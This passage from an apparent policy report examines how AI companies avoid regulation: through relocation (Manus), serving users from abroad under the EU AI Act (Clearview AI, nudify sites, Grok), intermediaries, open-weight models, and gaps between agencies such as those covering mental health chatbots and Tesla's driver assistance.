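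Chinese authorities opened a review within weeks. In March 2026 they called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, as Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters. Meta said the deal met all legal requirements. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to cancel the deal. The commission gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

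Commentators have therefore had to infer China's legal argument. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block* suggests that China based its claim on the founders, data and know-how that still tied Manus to the country. The law firm O’Melveny points out that the order referred to the Manus "project" instead of a legal entity, as if to disregard the company's incorporation in Singapore.

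Whatever the legal argument, China could act because two of the founders were on its territory. Turkey could try Lieutenant Demons in 1926 for the same reason. A home government would find it harder to reach a company whose founders had all left and stayed away. This method would also be harder to use if the government's courts would not let it stop people from travelling.

By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had created since the acquisition. By September, it was independent again under its founding team, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent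 Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reported that its ownership was still unsettled and described the company as still based in Singapore, so China's reversal of the sale had not undone the company's move there.

Manus is weak evidence that companies move to escape AI safety rules. O'Melveny describes such relocations as a way for Chinese technology companies to cope with conflicting Chinese and US restrictions, and China blocked the sale under its foreign investment rules. Fortune (2026) compares Manus with TikTok and the fashion company Shein, which also set up in Singapore under pressure from Beijing or Washington. It concludes that the strategy worked for neither.

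### Threats to leave and actual moves

Companies' statements about where they will operate are a poor substitute for records of where they went. In December 2016 Uber said it did not plan to seek a California permit, but by March 2017 it had one. Inference Magazine reports that Meta was considering a move from Delaware to Texas, which does not show that it moved. In a survey, European and British developers reported delayed launches, but delays are not evidence of relocation either.

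Relocations caused by AI regulation are hard to count because companies may also move because of taxes, investors, energy prices or access to chips. Even a single company's reasons can be hard to separate. Uber had started testing in Arizona before its dispute with California, and Manus had to worry about two governments.

Inference Magazine expects companies to find it easier to relocate as AI agents do more of the work, because moving software between data centres is easier than moving employees. Companies would then choose places with computing capacity, cheap electricity and favourable regulation. For now, headquarters, managers and shareholders tie firms to particular places.

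Regulation can also attract companies. In June 2026, US restrictions temporarily blocked access to Fable 5, an advanced model from the American developer Anthropic, and disrupted businesses and governments in Europe. In the opinion article *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (2026), Toma writes that Austria then reportedly urged the EU to explore attracting Anthropic to build a stronger presence there, with legal predictability as the selling point. Although this was a government's invitation rather than a company's decision to move, it runs against the assumption that developers always prefer the place with the fewest rules. A company may accept more duties if the government is less likely to change them suddenly.

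Toma doubts that the offer would free Anthropic from US pressure. The US has about three-quarters of the world's computing capacity for frontier AI, and American companies supply around 70% of Europe's cloud market. A developer headquartered in Vienna would still need American chips and cloud services, and the US government could restrict either.

### Choosing among the EU's sandboxes

Companies can also look for a friendlier regulator within the EU. The AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The version adopted in 2024 set a deadline of August 2026. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that national authorities may interpret the Act differently, tempting companies into "sandbox arbitrage", or shopping around for a regulator.

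Governments have a reason to compete for these companies. Some hope that an early sandbox will encourage AI businesses to launch in their country, and Ahern cites studies of financial technology in which introducing a sandbox was associated with more venture investment. A company might look for the authority that answers fastest, or the one most likely to accept its safeguards.

The Act limits what such a company can gain. According to Ahern, authorities cannot relax the legal rules for participants the way some financial regulators do in their sandboxes. Completing a sandbox also does not create a presumption that the product complies with the Act, so the company must still go through the normal conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. Article 57 does protect participants from administrative fines under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in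 good faith. This makes the choice of authority matter more, because lenient guidance would also reduce the risk of a fine.

Ahern wants the European Commission and the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative, to issue common rules and guidance before national practices diverge. Companies may also avoid sandboxes altogether, since they are voluntary, if they worry about confidentiality and find it simpler to comply by following the EU's technical standards. Ahern examined the member states' preparations in June 2025, more than a year before the original deadline, so the warning about arbitrage is based on companies' incentives and not on observed cases.

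## Serving users from outside a regulator's reach

An AI company based outside a strict regulator's country can still serve customers there through a website. Any harm falls where the customers or their victims live. The company doesn't have to move, so the cost of moving in the break-even formula is zero, and the choice depends mostly on whether the foreign regulator can make the company pay.

To enforce its rules against a company outside its jurisdiction, a regulator needs a law that covers the company. It must find out who runs the service, deliver legal papers to them, and then collect a fine. It must also get the conduct to stop, which a paid fine does not guarantee.

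### The EU AI Act's claim on foreign providers

The AI Act applies to providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. Article 2, as reproduced in ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, also covers deployers in the EU, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work. The Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". It therefore applies to a Canadian company that sells diagnostic software to a hospital in Lyon, and to one that keeps the software in Toronto and sends the hospital only the results.

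*Recital 22* in the Act's preamble, published by the European Commission, explains the rule about outputs. It describes a European company that hires a foreign contractor for work involving a high-risk AI system. The contractor receives data from the EU, runs the system in its own country and sends back the output, so the system never enters the EU. The recital says that, to prevent circumvention, the Act should apply to the contractor if the output is "intended to be used in the Union".

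The recital's word "intended" does not appear in Article 2. If a client forwarded a Canadian firm's results to Paris without telling the firm, the article would seem to cover the firm, but the recital might not. Recitals help judges interpret a law but do not override its articles, so a court would have to decide how much the firm needed to know.

Foreign providers of high-risk systems, and most foreign providers of general-purpose models, must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before they sell there. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the authorities, so the regulator has someone in the EU to question. The representative must resign if the provider breaks the Act. The Act also covers representatives themselves, as the text on Better Regulation shows.

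This helps mainly with companies willing to cooperate, because a company that intends to ignore the Act can also ignore the duty to appoint anyone. For high-risk systems, this duty is postponed until at least December 2027.

### A screening model behind a human summary

Suppose an employer in Lyon receives 500 job applications and sends them to a recruitment firm in Toronto. The firm's AI model scores every applicant. A recruiter reads the files of the 20 applicants with the highest scores and writes half a page about each. The employer receives these summaries but not the scores.

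The firm has not placed its model on the EU market, because nobody in Europe can buy it or log in to it. The employer can say that it bought a recruiter's advice and did not deploy an AI system. That leaves the rule about outputs, and the firm would argue, as Yew and colleagues anticipated, that only a human decision reached the EU.

This argument has some force for the 20 applicants whose files the recruiter read, but it is weak for the other 480 because nobody looked at their files. The score alone eliminated them, and the employer relied on that when it chose whom to interview. The arrangement also closely matches the example in Recital 22, and the firm knew it was working for an employer in Lyon. A court would probably find that the Act applied.

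The case would be harder if the recruiter had read all 500 files with the scores beside them, because the scores might then have swayed every decision or none. Yew and colleagues point out that people tend to rely too much on AI advice, so the applicants could be treated almost as badly even though the firm's legal position would be stronger.

A company could also replace the recruiter with ordinary software. Yew and colleagues imagine a video service whose AI models, all outside the EU, label the speech and images in each clip. A simple rule-based program, also outside the EU, merges the labels into one tag, and only the tag reaches European users. Courts may not accept arguments based on where the software runs. Google once argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because the processing took place on remote servers. The judge refused to dismiss the case, noting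 that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

Even a clear legal answer would do little to help a French authority that had never heard of the model. The summaries look like any recruiter's work, and the scores are on a computer in Toronto that French inspectors are not allowed to search. The authority would do better to start with the employer in Lyon, which has a copy of the contract. But the employer may not know how the firm chose the 20 unless it asked.

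### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition database, which it sells mainly to police forces. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it a total of roughly €100 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which also applies to some companies abroad. Clearview had paid none of it by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines* (2025), an investigation by Greek and Italian journalists.

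The regulators had trouble delivering their decisions. Greece fined Clearview €20 million in July 2022 and sent the notice through its consulate in New York, where the company lists its legal address. According to a consular document from September 2024, nobody came to receive it. Italy also tried its consulate and got no reply, and its state lawyers suggested hiring an American law firm. The GDPR requires companies like Clearview to name a representative in the EU, but Clearview never did.

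Collecting the money was harder still, because Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in the EU. Greece's revenue authority told Solomon that it had no agreement with the US to enforce each other's administrative penalties. A Greek official said the regulator had imposed the maximum fine to "name and shame" Clearview and did not expect to be paid.

The regulators only partly stopped the conduct. The Dutch fine of €30.5 million, dated 16 May 2024, came with four orders that effectively required Clearview to end its operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Clearview replied that it had no customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it. Solomon found that people in the EU could apparently reach Clearview's search tool only through a virtual private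 network (VPN), which hides a user's location. But European faces seem to have stayed in the database. Clearview's former chief executive said the company could not remove French residents from it because a photograph does not show a person's citizenship.

The Dutch regulator then turned to people it might be able to reach, warning Dutch organisations that they could face penalties for using Clearview and beginning to look into whether the company's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint, which could expose executives to jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). A conviction might matter more to executives than a fine, since they could be arrested if they travelled to Europe.

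Clearview did not contest most of the European decisions and appealed only in the UK, as CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* notes. The British case has therefore produced the fullest argument about whether such a law covers it:

- **May 2022.** The Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice.
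- **October 2023.** The First-tier Tribunal cancelled both. It held that Clearview was within the law's territorial scope, because its work related to its clients' monitoring of people in the UK. But those clients were foreign governments, whose activities European law does not cover, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains.
- **October 2025.** The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), it held that serving foreign police forces did not put a private company beyond UK law. It sent the case back for the lower tribunal to consider the fine itself.
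- **October 2026.** The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge over three days.

According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the court must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether working for foreign states takes it outside the law. No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. Clearview also argues that an order to delete its data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Its decision to fight the case suggests that it takes the British order seriously. But more than four years after the fine, the courts are still deciding whether the regulator had the power to impose it. If the regulator wins, it will still have to defend the fine and then collect it from a company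 in New York.

An unpaid fine is poor evidence by itself that a company is out of a regulator's reach, because big companies with European offices also leave fines unpaid. Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Google, Meta and TikTok, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable, so companies can delay payment for years by appealing. These companies have property in Ireland, and the state can collect if it wins.

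### Nudify services

"Nudify" services use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Unlike Clearview, which has a known name and address, the operators of these sites often hide behind shell companies, so regulators and victims can struggle to find anyone to sue.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, which had received about 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The defendants included companies in the US, Britain and Estonia, and others Chiu could not yet name. By mid-2025 his office reported that ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. One American company, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business.

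A private victim had more trouble reaching a company abroad. In October 2025 a teenager in New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff, a service that a classmate had allegedly used on her photograph. The company was registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believed that its operators lived in Belarus. Three months later, TechCrunch reported that the lawyers were still trying to serve the company with the lawsuit.

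Regulators have had some success against operators they could identify. In November 2025 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, fined Itai Tech, one of the companies in Chiu's lawsuit, £50,000 for letting children see pornography by failing to check users' ages. The fine did not cover making fake nudes of people without their consent.

### Grok and geoblocking

Regulators could easily find X, the social network, which had offices in Dublin and London and sold advertising across Europe. In late December 2025 its users discovered that Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, would edit photographs of women on request to show them in bikinis or wearing less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that it had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

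Governments reacted within days. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed the next day. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, as did California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. French prosecutors searched X's Paris office in early February.

On 14 January X announced that the Grok account on its network would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This applied to every user, but X blocked newly generated images of real people in underwear or swimwear only where such images were illegal. It did this by geoblocking, which means switching off a service or feature for users who appear to be in a given place.

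Geoblocking let X easily obey each country's law while keeping the feature everywhere else. Geoblocking can work tolerably well for online casinos, since the gambler is usually the person the law protects. But the victim of a fake nude can be in a different country from the user who makes it. If a man in a country without a ban makes a fake nude of a woman in Lyon, blocking French users doesn't protect her. Users in France can also get around a block with a VPN.

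X's measures were also incomplete. In early February, Reuters journalists reported that Grok had produced sexualised images for most of their test requests, even when the journalists said the person shown had not consented. Ofcom found a gap in British law. It could investigate X as a place where people share images, but said the Online Safety Act did not allow it to investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app.

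Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X had promised safeguards. Both countries got those promises by shutting the company out of their markets, which it had an incentive to re-enter, and neither had to collect a fine. The operator of an anonymous nudify site, who can reopen the site under a new name, has much less reason to negotiate.

### The EU ban of December 2026

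The Grok episode strengthened demands in the EU for an outright ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament approved a ban in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, as part of the amendments to the AI Act, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December. It applies to people who use such systems and to providers that lack reasonable safeguards, and it carries the Act's highest fines.

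In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) and his colleague Benjamin Shultz reported that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still reachable from at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites had received over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The only site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. That is consistent with the ban working best on operators inside the EU, but it is a single site, and its owner may have closed it for other reasons.

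The researchers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight sites removed some of her clothing, and six undressed her completely for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. The only safeguard was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent. The test did not create an image of the kind the law bans, because the woman did not exist, but a tick-box seems unlikely to protect a real woman.

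Judging the ban by its first day would be unfair, because national authorities had not had time to bring a case and the Commission was still collecting comments on its draft guidelines. The audit is more useful as a baseline, since repeating it in six months would show which sites remain.

### Pressure on intermediaries

A regulator that can't reach a provider may be able to reach the companies that provider depends on. Users of a nudify service, for example, find it through a search engine, an advertisement or an app store. They reach the site through an internet service provider and may pay by card. Many of these companies have offices and assets in the regulator's own country.

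The Commission used this route on the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudification apps. It sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps from spreading, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The requests did not order the companies to remove anything. But the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, and Google cannot avoid a fine by disappearing, as a nudify site can.

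Nudify sites have relied heavily on large American companies. In July 2025 Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis co-founded, examined 85 of the sites and found that 62 used hosting or content delivery from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 54 used Google's sign-in system. In principle, a few companies could have disrupted most of the market.

Losing a supplier can force a site to close. MrDeepfakes, then the largest website for fake pornography of real people, closed in May 2025. It told its users that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and that the resulting loss of data made it impossible to continue.

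Other services have survived partial cut-offs. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that the app stores had removed the nudify app ClothOff and most social networks had banned it, but that people could still use it on the web and through a Telegram bot. Meta sued the Hong Kong operator of CrushAI, another nudify app, in June 2025, saying that the company kept placing advertisements after Meta had removed earlier ones.

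Total traffic gives little sign that the market has shrunk. The 16 sites in Chiu's lawsuit averaged about 33 million visits a month in early 2024, and the ten sites in the December 2026 audit had 38 million in October. These counts suggest that other sites took over much of the traffic when some of the first group closed, but they cannot show growth because they cover different sites and may use different methods.

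The best measurements of this kind of displacement come from film and music piracy, where British courts have ordered internet providers to block sites hosted abroad. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang, 2020) examines how users responded to two rounds of blocking. When providers blocked only the Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly went to other pirate sites or used VPNs, and did not use legal services more. When providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, those sites' users pirated less and increased their use of legal subscription services by 7% to 12%.

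This suggests that authorities should act against many nudify sites at once and keep targeting new ones. The comparison with piracy is imperfect because a pirate who gives up can subscribe to Netflix, whereas someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute. Such users might search harder for another site, but some might try a nudify service only because it was the first search result.

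Search results are a weak point in the current rules. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with fake pornography. Eight appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudify tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. For 26 members, Google still listed results from domains that had been removed, for example because authorities had seized them.

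Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result for a domain once authorities seize it. They also want app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to check the businesses they serve. The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest platforms, but most of the harm Shultz and colleagues found was on small sites, often offshore.

Wider duties could lead payment firms that risk a fine to drop lawful artists and sex educators along with nudify sites. The duties would also work less well against services that take cryptocurrency and use hosts that ignore complaints.

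### Models that anyone can download

All these methods require a service that somebody can block, fine or cut off. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and a person with a good graphics card can run it at home without an account, a payment or a connection to the developer. The user can often remove any filter the developer built in, or retrain the model without it.

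The AI Act exempts much open-source AI from its duties, but Yew and colleagues note that the exemption does not cover prohibited practices. Using a downloaded model to digitally undress a real person is therefore as illegal as using a website to do it. Shultz and colleagues nevertheless ask the EU to deal explicitly with the misuse of open-weight models. A site operator who loses a server can also install the same model on a new one, so open weights make it easier for a service to return after it is shut down.

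Intermediaries still have some influence over how people get these models. Civitai, an American website where people share image models, banned models made to depict real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models. Even removing a file from both sites leaves the copies that people have already downloaded.

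*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation because people can adapt it to so many uses. It proposes that lawmakers start from a harmful use and look for constraints along the chain of people and companies involved. For fake nudes made at home, that chain includes the sites that share specialised models, the networks where the pictures circulate and the person who made them. That person is often in the same country as the victim, or even the same school, and so within reach of the local police. But the police are unlikely to hear of the picture unless someone sees it and reports it.

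## Products that fall between sectoral agencies

A company can escape oversight without moving or hiding if it sells a product that no agency in its country treats as its responsibility.

Legislatures usually define an agency's mandate by a type of product, by how people use it, or by what the seller claims it does. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets standards for most food, but the Department of Agriculture covers meat and poultry. Fair-lending rules apply to software when a bank uses it to decide on loans, even if its maker built it for something else. Toothpaste is a cosmetic if the seller claims it whitens teeth and a drug if the seller claims it reduces cavities.

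A general-purpose AI model fits none of these definitions well. The same chatbot can write a children's story, draft a legal letter and talk someone through a panic attack. Wang and colleagues contrast such models with software built for one task. Hiring and credit-scoring software raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can cover both. The uses of a general-purpose model often have little in common except technical properties such as the model's size and training compute. Rules for the model itself therefore tend to be broad but shallow. A sectoral agency can write more detailed rules, but only for uses within its mandate, and the developer might not say its model is intended for any of them.

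### Why legislatures create gaps and overlaps

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen analysed such problems in a 2006 article, *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law*. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) explains that a legislature can give power to one agency or several, and can cover all of a policy area or only part of it. Jurisdictions overlap when two agencies receive the same power, and "underlap" when neither receives it. A vague statute can leave it unclear whether two agencies, one or none have the power.

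Gersen suggests that lawmakers may sometimes be vague on purpose, so that agencies compete for jurisdiction by building expertise. But agencies don't always want more jurisdiction. The FDA insisted for years that it had no authority over tobacco before it claimed some in the 1990s, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued in the Supreme Court that it could not regulate greenhouse gases. An agency short of staff might take an equally narrow view of its power over chatbots.

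*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) collects reasons why the US Congress divides power among agencies. Committees want the agencies they oversee to get a share of the power. Lawmakers may choose two agencies with different priorities as a compromise, or because they want the expertise of both. Many divisions arose by accident as successive Congresses added duties to old statutes. Members of Congress will probably resist changing a division that benefits them, but they might welcome fixing an accidental one. Most gaps in AI oversight are probably accidental, since many of the statutes are older than the technology.

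Overlap between agencies can protect the public. In Freeman and Rossi's example, if the agency responsible for drilling safety on an offshore oil rig fails to enforce its standards, a Coast Guard inspection may still find the violation. An industry also has to spend more to win over two agencies than one.

Gersen compares overlapping agencies to the spare engine on a jet, but notes that an official, unlike an engine, might work less hard because there is another. In a model by the political scientist Michael Ting, adding an agency improves results when the agencies' aims are far from the legislature's, but worsens them when the aims are close, because each agency tends to leave the work to the other. Overlap can also cause delay. Weaver (2014) quotes a complaint that the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account, languished among the five agencies that had to write it.

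### Chatbots for mental health in the US

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA judges intent largely from the maker's labels and advertising.

Suppose a start-up builds an app on a licensed language model. If it advertises the app as a treatment for depression, the app is a medical device and would normally need the FDA's authorisation, backed by clinical evidence. If it advertises the same app as a companion for stressful days, the app is probably a wellness product and needs no authorisation, even though a user with depression could have the same conversation with it.

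The FDA kept this distinction when it revised its wellness guidance in January 2026. Sellers of wellness products must avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment, according to *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a note by the law firm AGG. The FDA will also now ease enforcement for some programs that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

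Most digital mental health products on the market are consumer wellness apps that the FDA has not reviewed, according to an agency paper on these products. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argues that chatbots regularly function as mental health tools whatever their developers call them. The research institute also says that many developers deliberately choose labels such as "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid the device rules. Choosing a label for that reason is a form of avoision. But a company that sells a general assistant may never have planned for people to use it as a therapist, and outsiders may not be able to tell the two cases apart.

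Companies that openly claim to treat an illness face much harder questions. In November 2025 the FDA asked an advisory committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for people with major depression. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the members hesitated to recommend it without a clinician's oversight for higher-risk patients, including children and people at risk of suicide. A companion app can reach the same people without anyone asking its maker whether they should use it unsupervised.

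By late 2026 the FDA had not authorised any generative AI product for a mental health condition. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by an app maker, found none among the 1,614 AI device authorisations on the agency's list in September. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices for comment. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

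The paper proposes assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the idea but wants the FDA not to apply it to software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. A companion chatbot that a suicidal teenager relies on would score high on both criteria. Under the Chamber's reading, the FDA would assess it only if it counted as a device.

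The FDA may also struggle to defend a wider reading of its powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over AI that can do a doctor's work, work that states have traditionally controlled by licensing doctors. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges also no longer defer to an agency's interpretation merely because a statute is ambiguous.

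**The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** covers some of what the FDA leaves out. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, so it could sue a company that falsely advertised its chatbot as a licensed therapist. But it doesn't approve products before they go on sale. A company that avoids medical claims also reduces its exposure to both agencies, because the FTC has fewer statements to prove false. The FTC can still argue that a product is unfair without proving a claim false, but it has to show substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid. In September 2025, as part of a study, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. The orders did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

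**State legislatures** moved faster. Four laws passed in 2025 define the regulated product in different ways:

- **Nevada** prohibits companies from representing that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, and from offering one programmed to do so.
- **Utah** regulates chatbots that a company presents as therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. The company must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and faces limits on selling their data.
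- **Illinois** reserves therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for administrative support but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy.
- **California** regulates companion chatbots by their ability to meet a user's social needs, even if the company says nothing about health. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and injured users can sue.

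California's and Utah's definitions are the hardest to avoid by changing an advertisement. Illinois exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a company's wording matters there. None of the four laws requires a company to show before launch that its chatbot is effective. The laws give users some protection while the FDA decides what to do, though a federal override of state AI laws could remove that protection.

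### Driver assistance and robotaxis in California

In California, three agencies share oversight of self-driving cars. The state's DMV decides which cars may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides who may carry paying passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets vehicle safety standards and can order recalls.

Several of their rules depend on the car's level on an engineering scale. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road at all times. At Levels 3 to 5, the software drives without constant human supervision under at least some conditions. The table shows the main duties as of mid-2025.

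| Rule | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permit for testing | Not needed | Needed |
| Reports to the DMV of disengagements during tests | None | Every year |
| CPUC permit for paid rides | Ordinary permit for a chauffeured service | Special permit, with regular data on trips |
| Crash reports to NHTSA | Serious crashes, if the system was on within 30 seconds of impact | Serious crashes and many minor ones |
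| NHTSA recalls for safety defects | Apply | Apply |

Tesla tells regulators that the system it sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2. California rejected a similar argument from Uber in 2016 but has not yet rejected Tesla's. In early 2022 the state's DMV said it was reconsidering the Level 2 classification, but Tesla kept it. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California from 2020 to 2024, although its customers were using the system on the state's roads.

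In July 2025 Tesla began offering rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee behind the wheel and its driving software switched on. It held only the California Public Utilities Commission's ordinary permit for chauffeured cars, which the commission said did not allow it to carry the public in an autonomous vehicle, even with a driver. Tesla could run the service because the law treated the employee as the driver. Waymo, which offered driverless rides in San Francisco, needed permits from both the DMV and the commission and had to give the commission data on its trips.

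The distinction is defensible because an attentive driver can correct the software's mistakes, but the crash in Tempe showed how much this depends on the driver paying attention. The classification also deprives regulators of the data they need to check whether supervision works. California's DMV could not compare Tesla's disengagements with Waymo's because Tesla did not have to report any.

Two other powers narrow the gap. NHTSA can order a recall of cars at any level of automation, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The California DMV also licenses car makers and dealers, so it can act against misleading advertisements. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", which advertised a more autonomous car than the one Tesla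 had described to regulators.

When all three agencies have power over the same car, overlap can work as Freeman and Rossi describe, because a company that wants to hide something has to mislead several regulators. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over and dragged her about six metres. The DMV said that Cruise had not shown it the video of the dragging and that it had learned of the video from another agency. Cruise disputed this account. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and NHTSA and the CPUC later penalised the company for incomplete reporting.

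### Three tiers of avoision under the EU AI Act

Tesla and the makers of wellness apps benefit from a legal category, though they may not have designed their products to fit it. Yew and colleagues examine how companies might deliberately seek such benefits under the EU AI Act. They worked through the Act's text, proposed ways a company might respond to each boundary, and kept only those that met their three tests for avoision. They also looked for current examples or, more often, precedents in other fields. They sorted the results into three tiers by how much of the Act still applies to the company.

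In the scope tier, a company argues that the Act does not cover its product at all, because the product is not an "AI system" or has no relevant connection to the EU. The human summary of a foreign model's scores, discussed earlier, is one example. A precedent comes from genetically modified crops. When the EU began regulating them, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. However, EU lawmakers had expressly exempted these older techniques, which weakens the comparison.

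**Exemptions.** A company whose product is within the Act's scope may claim an exemption. The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research and development, and does not clearly exclude commercial research. Its open-source exemption does not fully define what a company must release. Lawmakers wanted to encourage innovation and shared knowledge, but a company might claim either exemption while sharing little that others can use. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling did not qualify for that exemption. A court may therefore find that conduct breaks a rule even when it seems to follow the letter of it.

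**Categories.** A company in this tier accepts that the Act applies but seeks a category with lighter duties. There are three such boundaries:

- **The type of AI.** A system built for certain uses in education is high-risk. A general-purpose model that schools also happen to use has fewer duties, so developers have a reason to describe their product as general.
- **The level of risk.** The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Some models just below the threshold may be as dangerous as those above it.
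- **The company's role.** A provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, has more duties than a deployer. Under EU privacy law, Microsoft has already referred students' questions about their data to their schools, on the ground that the schools controlled it.

The precedent for this tier is a car that Chrysler designed around 2001 to count as a light truck. Light trucks faced lighter environmental rules than passenger cars.

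Yew and colleagues recommend that lawmakers clarify that adding a person or simple software to an AI system does not take it outside the Act. They also say technical standards should specify what a developer must release to qualify as open source. For the categories, they suggest replacing companies' own risk assessments with independent ones and setting standard ways to count training compute and choose performance tests.

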